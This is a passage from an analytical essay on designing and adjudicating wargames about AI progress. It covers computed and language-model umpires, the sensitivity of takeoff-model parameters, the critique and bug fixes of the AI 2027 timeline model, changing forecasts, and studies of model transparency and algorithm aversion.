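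The exercise requires no calculation, so other groups can adapt it without knowing how to run a takeoff model. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, rewrote it for 19 leaders of the animal movement, who met in Warsaw in September 2025. In their game, vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and at first the strike worked. After the second of four rounds, the players learned that US labs had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. The company could then replace the strikers, and the US government ordered it to fire them. If the announcement had come a round later, the participants might have left with a better opinion of strikes.

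### A computed result that the umpire may override

In hybrid adjudication, a computer model replaces the rule book in a semi-rigid game. Someone enters the players' orders, the model calculates a result or a range of results, and the umpire accepts, modifies or ignores it. The umpire's decision becomes the starting point for the next round.

CSIAC, an information centre of the US Defense Department, describes two systems of this kind that the Georgia Tech Research Institute was developing for military games. One is a large touch screen that imitates a tabletop wargame, on which a referee can drag things around to change a situation the software has produced. The other uses physical pieces on a table, each marked with a code. A referee photographs the units in a fight with a phone or tablet, and the software calculates the result and stores it. Players can then look up the state of their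 own forces but only limited information about the enemy's.

The software can also produce a range of likely results and leave the choice to a die roll or the referees. This suits AI progress, where realistic ranges are wide. An umpire could choose METR's faster rate of software progress over the rate used in the worked round, for a stated reason, while still using the model.

Other events force the umpire to go outside the range. If the umpire announces that a power struggle has set A's research back three weeks but doesn't update the spreadsheet, A starts the next round with software 22 per cent better than the players think it has. After a few such rulings, the spreadsheet no longer matches the game. It's safer to change an input, here the number of days A spent on research, and let the model recalculate. A coup or a broken treaty may have no corresponding input, in which case the umpire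 has to adjudicate freely.

The main gain is a steadier umpire, as Epstein's re-runs of AI umpires showed. In the same test, however, a panel of four AI judges, each free to set its own number, disagreed with the rule book on 40 of 378 outcomes. The number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 outcomes changed in one direction and 16 in the other, so anyone who read only the success rate would have missed most of the disagreement. The disagreement mattered because one of the exercise's published findings rested on just 15 rulings, and every re-run of a judge changed how often that finding appeared.

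An umpire may also stop overriding the model. Once a screen shows an effective compute of 2.94, accepting the figure takes no effort, while changing it means arguing with participants who have already seen it. Rules that require a reason for changing a result but not for accepting one add to the pressure to accept it. Like any semi-rigid method, hybrid adjudication also saves the umpire no time.

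### A model before and after play

Paul Davis, a researcher at RAND, has argued for a sequence called model-game-model. Analysts build a model of the problem and use it to find which assumptions matter and which of those the model can't settle. They then design a game about the unsettled assumptions, and people play it under a human umpire. Afterwards, they use what the players did to correct or extend the model.

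The stage before play could help designers decide how to divide the players' time. In the worked round, theft reduced A's lead far more than the safety order did, so it deserves more of that time. The formulas can't predict whether a company would slow its own research to protect its weights, or would do so only after a first theft. A designer could put that choice to A's player in several sessions and add the most common response to the model as a rule.

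Running the model after play can check the umpire's rulings. Suppose an umpire without a spreadsheet let A's software double in efficiency every round, making it 16 times as efficient after four rounds. If A's growth starts at the worked round's pace and ideas get harder to find at a rate within METR's range (β between 0.3 and 1), the model gives an improvement of between 4.5 and 10.8 times. The umpire was too generous, unless A's AI had also become much better at research.

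The session is still useful if the umpire got this wrong. Suppose B decided to steal the software because it believed it was hopelessly behind. Analysts would still have learned something about how people act when they believe that, although they should not trust the month in which B made the decision. An error matters more in a training exercise, because officials may leave with a wrong idea of how fast AI advances and never see the corrected figures.

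RAND's Strategy Assessment System, software from the 1980s, would suit the last stage. It accepted both human players and AI players that followed rules written by experts, according to *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024). With a system like that, analysts can write rules that describe how people behaved in a game, give those rules to artificial players and rerun the game under other assumptions.

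The AI Futures Project has done something similar less formally. More than a dozen exercises informed *AI 2027*, which now sets the pace of later ones. The Montréal organisers recommend the scenario as background reading, and Parzival asked participants to spend at least ten minutes on it at home. If those players then race, steal weights and ignore their safety teams, they may be repeating what they read, so their choices are not independent evidence for the scenario.

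With this design, players don't have to wait for a calculation or accept a figure from a screen. But analysts find the umpire's mistakes too late to correct them, and every later order may have depended on one.

### A language model that reads the orders

Language models can read orders in ordinary English, which otherwise costs a human umpire several minutes each. One way to use them is as translators for a numerical model:

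1. A team writes an order, such as "prioritise safety".
2. The language model fills in a form with the company, the resource, the share to move and the start and end dates.
3. The team confirms the form or corrects it.
4. The spreadsheet calculates the result, and the umpire explains it.

Confirming the form is worth the few seconds it takes because, in the worked round, two reasonable readings of "prioritise safety" differed by almost three weeks of delay. Once the team has agreed to the form, the calculation gives the same result every time, even if the language model might have interpreted the order differently on another day. The form also needs a box for orders that do not fit the other fields. Without one, the language model may convert a treaty on joint testing into a percentage of compute because the form accepts nothing else.

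The language model can also adjudicate alone. In Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, the AI game master narrates what happens each round and updates each team's four scores, which run from 0 to 100. Teams see how much each of their own scores changed, but they don't see other teams' scores until the end, when the highest combined score wins. With five teams and six rounds, the game master makes 120 of these updates, and the rules give no formula for any of them.

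Contrary Sim has no dice, but its results may still depend on luck that players can't see. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same orders could produce a different story and different scores on another run, much as Epstein's AI umpires changed some of their own rulings. The game's makers nonetheless tell players that there is no luck.

The game gains speed and freedom. Teams have two minutes to submit one to three orders on any subject, including leaks to newspapers and offers to a rival's researchers, and one program resolves them all. A human game master would struggle to resolve fifteen such orders at once.

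### What trials of AI umpires found

Snow Globe is an open-source system from In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that serves US intelligence agencies. Language models can play, umpire and analyse its wargames. Hogan and Brennen explain that, to umpire a game, the software sends a language model a running history of the game, the players' plans and a request to combine those plans into a story of the next month. Adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the request was enough to produce events that no player had ordered, such as riots.

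Hogan and Brennen tested Snow Globe on a crisis between two invented countries, each led by an AI player with the character of a dove or a hawk. They ran each pairing 20 times. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, four times with one of each and 14 times with two hawks. The players' characters therefore affected the outcome, although the hawks' instructions mentioned starting a war, and the difference between one and four could easily be chance. The test did not check whether the umpire's rulings were plausible. When the umpire failed, it usually repeated itself or invented plans that the players had not made. Invented plans are a serious fault in an exercise, because a team may have to answer for an order it never gave. But Snow Globe could run on a model small enough for a gaming laptop, and far stronger models have appeared since.

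*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint game that In-Q-Tel and the CIA then held in April 2025. Six people worked with AI assistants on a response to a geopolitical crisis. Respondents rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had helped them or their team reach their goals. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so probably only four people answered. Some findings are relevant to umpires, such as that long AI answers put people off, but the game tested advice to players, not adjudication.

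The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a more direct trial. In November 2025, the centre ran the wargame *Frontlines of Rasputitsa* in three phases. When AI played the entire game alone, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When people and AI played together, the AI taught the rules well but was weaker at carrying them out. The centre then supplied the rules in a structured format, and compliance with the rules and the clarity of rulings improved significantly. The announcement gives no figures for these improvements. The result of the first phase should still worry designers, because players who hear a convincing story have little reason to check whether the umpire followed the rules.

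The US Army War College gave its language model a smaller role in Pacific Strategy, the Taiwan exercise. War Room reports that the instructors loaded both teams' plans into the model, which searched for points where the plans collided and recommended an outcome. For large battles, the instructors decided who won and the model supplied the loss figures, such as about 70 per cent of two Chinese amphibious brigades in a failed landing. The instructors also changed some outcomes to make students deal with a particular problem, such as recovering a disabled ship.

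The model received no criteria for its recommendations and used three of its own: the balance between risk and decisiveness, how well a plan combined different kinds of forces, and how it used allies. These happened to match the curriculum. In an exercise about AI, a model without set criteria might favor bold or well-written plans, and the instructors would find out only if they asked. War Room suggests giving the model a spreadsheet of criteria next time. The participating instructors judged the exercise a success but did not compare the model's recommendations with those of experts working without it.

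### Auditing a language model's rulings

When a spreadsheet produces an odd result, an analyst can trace it cell by cell to its cause. Anyone who dislikes the square root in the worked round can replace it. If an AI game master lowers a company's score by 8, the analyst can ask why, but the answer is more generated text, which may give good reasons for the ruling without identifying what caused it. The analyst also can't change one assumption while holding the others fixed, because the assumptions aren't stored separately.

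These designs need at least a log of the umpire's rulings. Epstein's test system records each ruling with its reasoning, confidence and inputs, so an analyst can find the ruling that changed the course of a game and see what information the umpire had. Epstein also proposes that anyone who relies on an AI judge publish an "adjudication statement", a paragraph explaining how it reached its rulings. For an AI exercise, that paragraph should name the exact model and the software around it. At the Army War College, the government's own tool kept freezing and groups moved to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, often on an instructor's personal subscription, so two seminars that reached different endings may have had different umpires.

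Fixed prompts remove another source of variation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players stepped back from a border crisis between two nuclear powers, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times and tested players, not umpires, but an umpire's instructions could matter as much. If a facilitator adds "make it exciting" in round three, that could change how the umpire decides outcomes for the rest of the game.

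The same prompt can still produce different rulings. Snow Globe randomises its output on purpose, to show a range of possible outcomes over many runs. This helps an analyst who has a hundred simulated games, but not a team that gets one ruling. Taking the median of several runs for each ruling would reduce the variation but would not remove a bias that all the runs share. Epstein also found that the spread of a panel's estimates did not show which rulings were fragile.

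Structured rules help more because they take decisions away from the language model, as NATO's third phase and Epstein's rule-book test both suggest. A designer can go further and keep the state of the game outside the model, listing chips, software and staff in a spreadsheet that the model can read but not edit. The spreadsheet then preserves earlier changes, such as the loss of a data centre to fire in round two. The model still interprets the teams' orders, but an analyst can check each interpretation against what the teams wrote.

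### The planned online version of the AI Futures exercise

In 2025, the AI Futures Project began looking for a developer to build an online version of its exercise, which it hoped millions of people would eventually play. Language models could take the other roles, so that nobody from the project had to facilitate. The online version might keep the prepared schedule, but software would make the rulings that a facilitator now makes by judgement.

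No such game had appeared by July 2026, when Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) presented the project's next large scenario, *AI 2040*. They planned to respond to its critics, were unsure what would follow, and did not mention an online exercise. The makers of Intelligence Rising already have an online version of their game, but told Axios that they find the board game's results more instructive.

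## How much the result depends on the model's assumptions

A spreadsheet gives the same result for the same orders, but that result depends on numbers a designer chose before play. In the worked round, moving 40 per cent of research compute to safety delayed company A by about 26 days. The formula behind that figure uses an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 1. The table shows the results of the same order at 2, where labour replaces compute more easily, and at 0.5, where it does so less easily, with A's inputs and the equal weights unchanged.

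| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed before the order | Research speed after | Cut | Time to do three months' work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.33 | 3.87 | 11% | 3.4 months | 11 days |
| 1 | 3.16 | 2.45 | 23% | 3.9 months | 26 days |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.13 | 38% | 4.8 months | 55 days |

Players in a game with the value set at 2 might conclude that safety delays a leading company by eleven days, while players in a game with it set at 0.5 might conclude that the delay is almost two months. Both groups could have given the same orders for the same reasons. An official who later argued against a safety rule because of the exercise might be relying on a single number that the designer chose.

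The equal weights also assume that compute and labour are equally important when K and L are both 1, before AI has multiplied A's labour by ten. At A's current position, a 1 per cent cut in compute slows research by 0.24 per cent if the elasticity is 2, and by 0.91 per cent if it is 0.5. A designer could instead set the weights so that a 1 per cent cut in compute slows research by 0.5 per cent at A's current position, whatever the elasticity. The same safety order would then cut research speed by 21, 23 or 25 per cent, depending on the elasticity, and the delay would be 24, 26 or 30 days.

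So most of the spread in the table comes from assuming that the two inputs were in balance before AI started to help, not from the elasticity alone. It is also defensible to assume that they are in balance now. A designer who copies an elasticity from a paper has to choose between these assumptions and may not realise it.

### Two answers from the same data

Researchers have at least tried to measure one of the two numbers, the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from how AI companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If the companies used far more compute per employee, compute can probably substitute for people. Their data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

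In the first version of the analysis, compute per employee rose by 2.58 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute. This elasticity of 2.58 means that labour and compute are good substitutes. The second version measures compute by the number of experiments it can pay for at close to the scale of the largest AI systems. Those systems kept growing, so the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages even though computation got cheaper. The resulting elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless they also get more experiments.

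In the worked round, with the original equal weights, the safety order would delay A by about 8 days if the elasticity were 2.58 and by 60 days if it were zero.

The two versions rest on different assumptions about how AI research works. The first is closer to the truth if small experiments predict how large systems will behave, since researchers can then get by with less compute, and the second is closer if an idea has to be shown to work at full scale before anyone can trust it. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which is right.

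Their data can't settle the question either. They had no figures for each company's research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. A different constant ratio would give the same elasticity, but a ratio that changed over the decade would distort both estimates, and they warn that the second could be "badly wrong". They also tried another way of pricing compute, which lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but the estimate fell from above 1, which indicates substitutes, to below 1, which indicates complements.

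Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 matters a great deal in the late rounds of a long exercise. Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity below 1 and a fixed stock of chips, AI can't set off an explosion in software progress unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. An explosion is possible if the elasticity is above 1. A designer who enters 0.5 has therefore nearly ruled out a software explosion before the first round.

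An elasticity from another paper may measure something different. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses a value below 1, but that value describes how easily one research task can replace another, and the model leaves out possible shortages of compute for experiments. Putting the value into the worked round's formula would use it for a purpose the model wasn't designed for.

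### What a critic found in the code

The choice of formula can matter more than any parameter, and the code may not work as intended. The best-documented example is the timeline model published with *AI 2027*. A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code and write-up in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) and concluded that the model had little support in either theory or data.

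The model estimates when AI companies will have a superhuman coder by extrapolating the growth of AI's time horizon, starting from 15 minutes. In the version that attracted most criticism, to which the forecasters gave about 45 per cent probability, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months in total (4.5/0.1), so the time horizon becomes infinite by then wherever it starts. titotal pointed out that, in this version, an AI starting with a time horizon of one nanosecond would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

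The result then depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. At 5 per cent, the time horizon would take 90 months to become infinite, and at 20 per cent it would take less than two years. The original simulations drew many other inputs at random from a range but used exactly 10 per cent every time. A caption on the scenario's website gave the figure as 15 per cent, which would shorten the time to 30 months.

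The critique found other differences between the model and its presentation:

- The "exponential" version also included a speed-up from AI's help with research, so it too grew faster than exponentially.
- The write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation ignored the curve and used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. titotal withdrew a claim that the write-up had left those dates out, but still thought it gave the wrong impression.
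- A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model. Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, confirmed this.
- When titotal ran the model backwards, AI research in 2022 came out at 0.6 times its normal speed, as if AI had been holding researchers back.

The last of these was a bug. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters' reply, explains that the code miscalculated the research speed-up between the present and the superhuman coder. Halfway there, it used a speed-up of 3.06 where Lifland had intended 1.87. Correcting this mistake alone moved the median date by about nine months. The forecasters also corrected everything else that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and made a few small improvements of their own. All the changes together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's parameters, a shift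 of nine rounds in an exercise with three-month rounds.

Other people had looked at the code without finding most of this. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that praises the critique, says its author had earlier experimented with setting the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious, but had still missed how strange the curve was and several of the other problems. Errors of this size aren't unique to *AI 2027*. According to the forecasters' reply, some key parameters in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model also seem to have been far off, and correcting them would move its median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

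The forecasters rejected most of the other criticisms. They answered the nanosecond example by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they expect doublings to get easier as AI gets more capable. This is a fair answer, and it also applies to game designers, who will get a takeoff that arrives far too soon if they move an exercise's opening date back two years and lower only the starting capability.

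The forecasters agreed with titotal that very different curves fit the same history. Two curves in titotal's critique, each with three adjustable numbers, matched the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave one of a few months. The forecasters still defended publishing a model, arguing that the alternative is intuition alone. They compared their work to wargames about Taiwan, which can prepare people for a war without predicting how it will go.

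The bugs did less damage to the scenario than one might infer from these numbers, because the scenario's dates did not come from the model. Lifland says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. The group developed the models and the story in parallel, and has said that it used the timeline and takeoff models mostly as a sanity check. Kokotajlo's median later moved to 2028, but the group kept the story in 2027 because a rewrite would have taken too long and changed little besides the dates.

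A model has to be more accurate to adjudicate a game than to serve as a sanity check on a forecast. A forecaster may still reach a sensible date when the sanity check is off by nine months, but the same error in the spreadsheet that runs a game may lead to the wrong company winning.

### Forecasts that change between sessions

Even a model without bugs goes out of date. The AI Futures Project published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) three months after releasing its new model. By then, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. By April, an exercise designed in January around Kokotajlo's date would have placed the automated coder about six three-month rounds later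 than his new median.

Some of the change came from new data. METR had revised its measurements, and newly tested systems had kept up the faster growth seen since 2024. But Kokotajlo also changed his mind about what an automated coder requires, which a designer who updated only the data would have missed. He cut the necessary time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

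By August, the AI Futures Project had added two more ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding. The coding method can be worked by hand. It subtracts 1 from the present speed-up, which leaves the part due to AI, and assumes that this part doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The part due to AI must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

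The present speed-up is a matter of dispute, though, and it changes the answer a great deal:

| Present coding speed-up | Source of the figure | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |

The study's figures are probably too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Both estimates describe the same year's technology, but the automated coder could arrive in September 2027 or in the spring of 2030, depending on which one the model uses.

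The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence for the dates, since he chose the inputs before calculating the results. But he supplied all three sets of inputs, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unintentionally leaned towards their existing views.

Two other changes in August affect how a designer should use the model. The project now assumes that a software improvement has no effect until a company trains a system with it, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The worked round's spreadsheet has no such delay, so A's effective compute rises as soon as its researchers find an improvement. The project also stated that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as the technology allows. Its forecasters had not previously agreed on whether to allow for governments slowing development.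 An exercise needs forecasts without a slowdown, because the players will decide whether one happens. If the model already includes a guess about how much regulation will slow AI, adding a delay for a treaty in round two will count the slowdown twice.

### New measurements to fit

AI companies have started to publish figures on their own research that a modeller in 2026 should take into account. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its coding agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

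METR's simplified model needs the share of all research tasks that AI can take over, but OpenAI's 46 per cent is the success rate on tasks of one length that people had chosen to hand over. If that figure were used as the share anyway, with returns to labour of 0.25, research would go 17 per cent faster than without AI, compared with 7 per cent in March.

Pretraining loss seems to offer a cleaner measure. It measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, before the later training that makes it useful, so lower is better. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in November 2026 and proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026),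 written for METR, analyses 13 OpenAI models released since 2022, all tested on code from the company's own files. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

A designer who read this as a research speed-up of seven would put OpenAI past the superhuman coder, which Kokotajlo and Lifland associate with a speed-up of five. Broader capability indices, including Epoch AI's, don't support that reading, because they show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch, that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Loss also misses part of what a company does. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out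 that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems.

The cause of the break is also uncertain. AI may be speeding up research, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and when it solved the problem, the gains from two years of human research arrived at once. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing.

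The two explanations would look the same at first and then lead to very different games. Suppose a company's software triples in efficiency every year, and then the growth rate doubles. During the first two three-month rounds, nobody could tell whether the faster rate would last. If it does, software becomes 81 times as efficient over the next two years. If it returns to normal after six months, the figure is about 16.

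There has been at least one earlier break of this sort. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company sped up only once, the cause may have been a new training method that they adopted at different times. A model with one growth rate for the whole industry would treat this as two accelerations, and Anthropic's later speedup would look like the start of a takeoff.

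Google DeepMind's account differs from the others. In October 2026, it reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview the following month, the lab's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. A modeller could reasonably give two rival companies in the same exercise different research speed-ups, and might have to change one of them before the next session. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so better data may not arrive in time to help.

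### Remedies and what they cost

A designer who doesn't know a parameter's value can draw it at random at the start of each session. A die roll could set the elasticity at 2, 1 or 0.5, and the umpire could keep it secret until the discussion afterwards, since real companies don't know it either. This stops one guess from shaping every session. But each session still uses only one value, and three sessions have a 22 per cent chance of covering all three. With so few sessions, it's better to assign each value once and accept that some of the differences between results will come from the players. The designer should draw related parameters together, because a starting capability and a growth rate that are each plausible may be implausible together.

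Running several models guards against a bad formula as well as a bad parameter. The calculations take seconds, but someone has to convert the players' orders into inputs for each model and explain why the results differ. The game also has to continue from a single position. If one model gives a takeoff and another a standstill, their average may be a future that is unlikely under both models.

Several models can also share a mistake. Most of those in use multiply hardware by software efficiency to get effective compute. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's model, argues that a better algorithm can be worth more to a developer with more compute. Its example is the change from an older language model design to the transformer. The reviewer estimated that this change raised the advantage of having more compute to the power of 1.18. If the algorithms B stole in the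 worked round had the same effect, A's lead after the theft would be 2.3 instead of 2.0, because A has twice as many chips. The reviewer also suspected that getting a model to reason step by step could speed up progress in a way that measures of software efficiency would miss. The models may also leave out inputs. Cunningham and colleagues include data as an input, but the worked round does not.

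Reporting a range is more honest than reporting one figure, and it works well in the written report of an analytic game, but a range is harder to use during play. A minister who hears that A's lead is between 2.9 and 4.8 still has to decide whether to negotiate, and each team will tend to remember the end of the range that suits it. An umpire could give the players one figure to act on and save the range for the discussion afterwards.

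The easiest remedy is to change the assumptions and check which conclusions still hold. In the worked round, A's lead grew even though A had moved compute to safety. The table shows the results of repeating that round under six sets of assumptions. In the last column, ideas get harder to find at the fastest rate in METR's range (β = 1), and a company with B's starting software begins at the same pace as before. A starts every run with a lead of 3.0.

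| Elasticity of substitution | A's lead after the safety order, no diminishing returns | A's lead after the safety order, strong diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The claim that A can devote resources to safety and still extend its lead holds easily in the first column. With strong diminishing returns, it barely holds at an elasticity of 1 and fails at 0.5. Changing only the elasticity or only the diminishing returns would not have revealed this failure. The reviewer of Davidson's model asked for this kind of test, in which all the parameters vary at once.

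Another conclusion is less sensitive to the assumptions. If B steals A's software at the end of the round, the lead falls to 2.0 in all six cases, and each time the theft reduces it more than the safety order does. An exercise could teach that lesson with some confidence even though nobody knows the elasticity, but the lesson is less interesting, as robust ones often are.

Running the spreadsheet backwards is another quick test, which exposed the bug in the *AI 2027* model. If a designer's formulas imply that AI slowed researchers down in 2022, the formulas contain an error. But none of these tests covers an assumption that nobody thinks to question. The original *AI 2027* simulations varied many inputs but always made each doubling 10 per cent shorter than the last.

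## Whether players can inspect and challenge the result

Players may question an assumption that the designer never thought to vary, but only if they know about it. Calling the model transparent does not guarantee that they will, because the word can mean four different things:

| What is open | Example from the worked round | Whom it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| The code is public | Anyone can download the spreadsheet and check every cell | A critic with days to spare |
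| The equations are visible | Players have the formula s = √(K × L) on a sheet of paper | A player planning an order |
| The umpire explains the result | "You lost 40 per cent of your research compute but kept your staff, so research slowed by 23 per cent" | A player who has just heard a ruling |
| Players can ask for a rerun | A's player asks for an elasticity of 0.5 and sees the delay rise from 26 days to 55 | A player who disagrees with an assumption |

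titotal found the errors in the *AI 2027* timeline model by examining its public code outside a game. A player with two minutes before the next order is due won't find a bug that way, but an umpire can help by explaining the result, even if the code is private. In World Climate, delegations can also ask for reruns.

Larger models are also harder to inspect and challenge. In the debate at the US Naval War College over computed adjudication, Compton and colleagues object that large simulations bury their assumptions so deep in code that even analysts can't fully explain or question the results. This objection applies only partly to AI exercises. The worked round's formulas would fit on a page, and so would METR's simplified model. The AI Futures Model is much larger, and a player who had all its parameters on paper might still be unable to tell which one produced a surprising result.

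### What players gain from seeing the model

Größler's *Structural Transparency as an Element of Business Simulators* describes an experiment on whether people play better when they can see how a simulator works. In it, 34 graduate students managed a simulated company. Two groups could open help pages on how the parts of the company affected one another, while a control group had only ordinary help pages. One of the first two groups also had a 45-minute lecture, with exercises, on how the parts interacted. The other two groups spent that time on business ratios. Everyone then played three scenarios of 15 periods each.

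Only the students who had heard the lecture on structure improved significantly on a test that asked what would happen in given situations. They also outscored the control group in the last scenario, where the company faced bankruptcy. The help pages had no detectable effect. Students opened them 11 to 13 times on average over 45 periods of play, and how often they did so explained only 4 per cent of the variation in scores.

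This is weak evidence for lectures. Each group had 10 to 12 members, and the lecture group's overall game scores were significantly better only when Größler pooled the other two groups. Earlier experiments found that people could repeat what such a lecture taught but controlled the system no better. Größler, Maier and Milling (2000), in *Enhancing Learning Capabilities by Providing Transparency in Business Simulators*, also concluded that the question needed more research.

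In a larger experiment, 247 students at a German university played the prime minister of a developing country. Every five years for 50 simulated years, they set spending on education, health and roads, and tried to raise income per person without running up debt. Before playing, one group read a text. A second group moved sliders for the three budgets and watched graphs of the results. A third group used the same sliders and graphs, but inside a diagram that showed what caused what.

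The final score was income per person less interest on debt. The median was 359 for the readers, 921 for the students with sliders alone and 842 for those who also had the diagram. Both slider groups scored significantly higher than the readers, but adding the diagram made no significant difference. The diagram did help understanding somewhat, as students who had seen it described more elements of a good strategy in writing.

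Trying things out therefore helped these players more than seeing why they worked. An AI exercise could easily copy this by letting each team enter practice orders in the spreadsheet for ten minutes before round one. But both experiments scored players against a model that was correct by definition. A takeoff spreadsheet contains its designer's guesses, and players who master it may come to trust those guesses too much.

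Seeing how a model works can even make its mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most with the help of a formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some people could see the weight it gave each fact. Both versions gave the same predictions. People who saw the weights of the two-fact formula were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed them no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact formula.

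One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, apparently because the extra detail distracted them from how unusual the apartment was. The difference almost disappeared when a note pointed this out. In another version, people made their own estimates before they saw the formula, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better.

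These findings are useful for an AI exercise, where players will also see a formula applied to a case it may not fit. Suppose A moves all its research compute to safety. K falls to zero, so the worked round's formula gives a research speed of zero, although A's staff could still read, think and tidy up code. To help players notice problems like this, a designer can keep the equation sheet short, have teams write down the delay they expect before they hear the calculated one, and have the umpire warn them when an order is unlike anything the model was built for.

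### A say in the figure

Players may care less about understanding a figure than about having some influence over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, and earned more for greater accuracy. Most of them first chose between their own predictions and those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with hourly bicycle rentals and a model that was off by about 80 bicycles.

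| Task | Change people could make to the model's predictions | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test ranks, first experiment | None | 32% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Test ranks, second experiment | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% |
| Bicycle rentals | None | 51% |
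| | Up to 50 bicycles each | 74% |

A change of two percentiles makes little difference when the average error is 17.5, but letting people make it had almost as much effect as letting them change a prediction by ten. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the model's predictions were more satisfied than those who could not, and that people limited to ten percentiles were about as satisfied as those with no limit. The limit also kept them closer to the model. In the second round, people who chose limited adjustment were wrong by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose unlimited adjustment.

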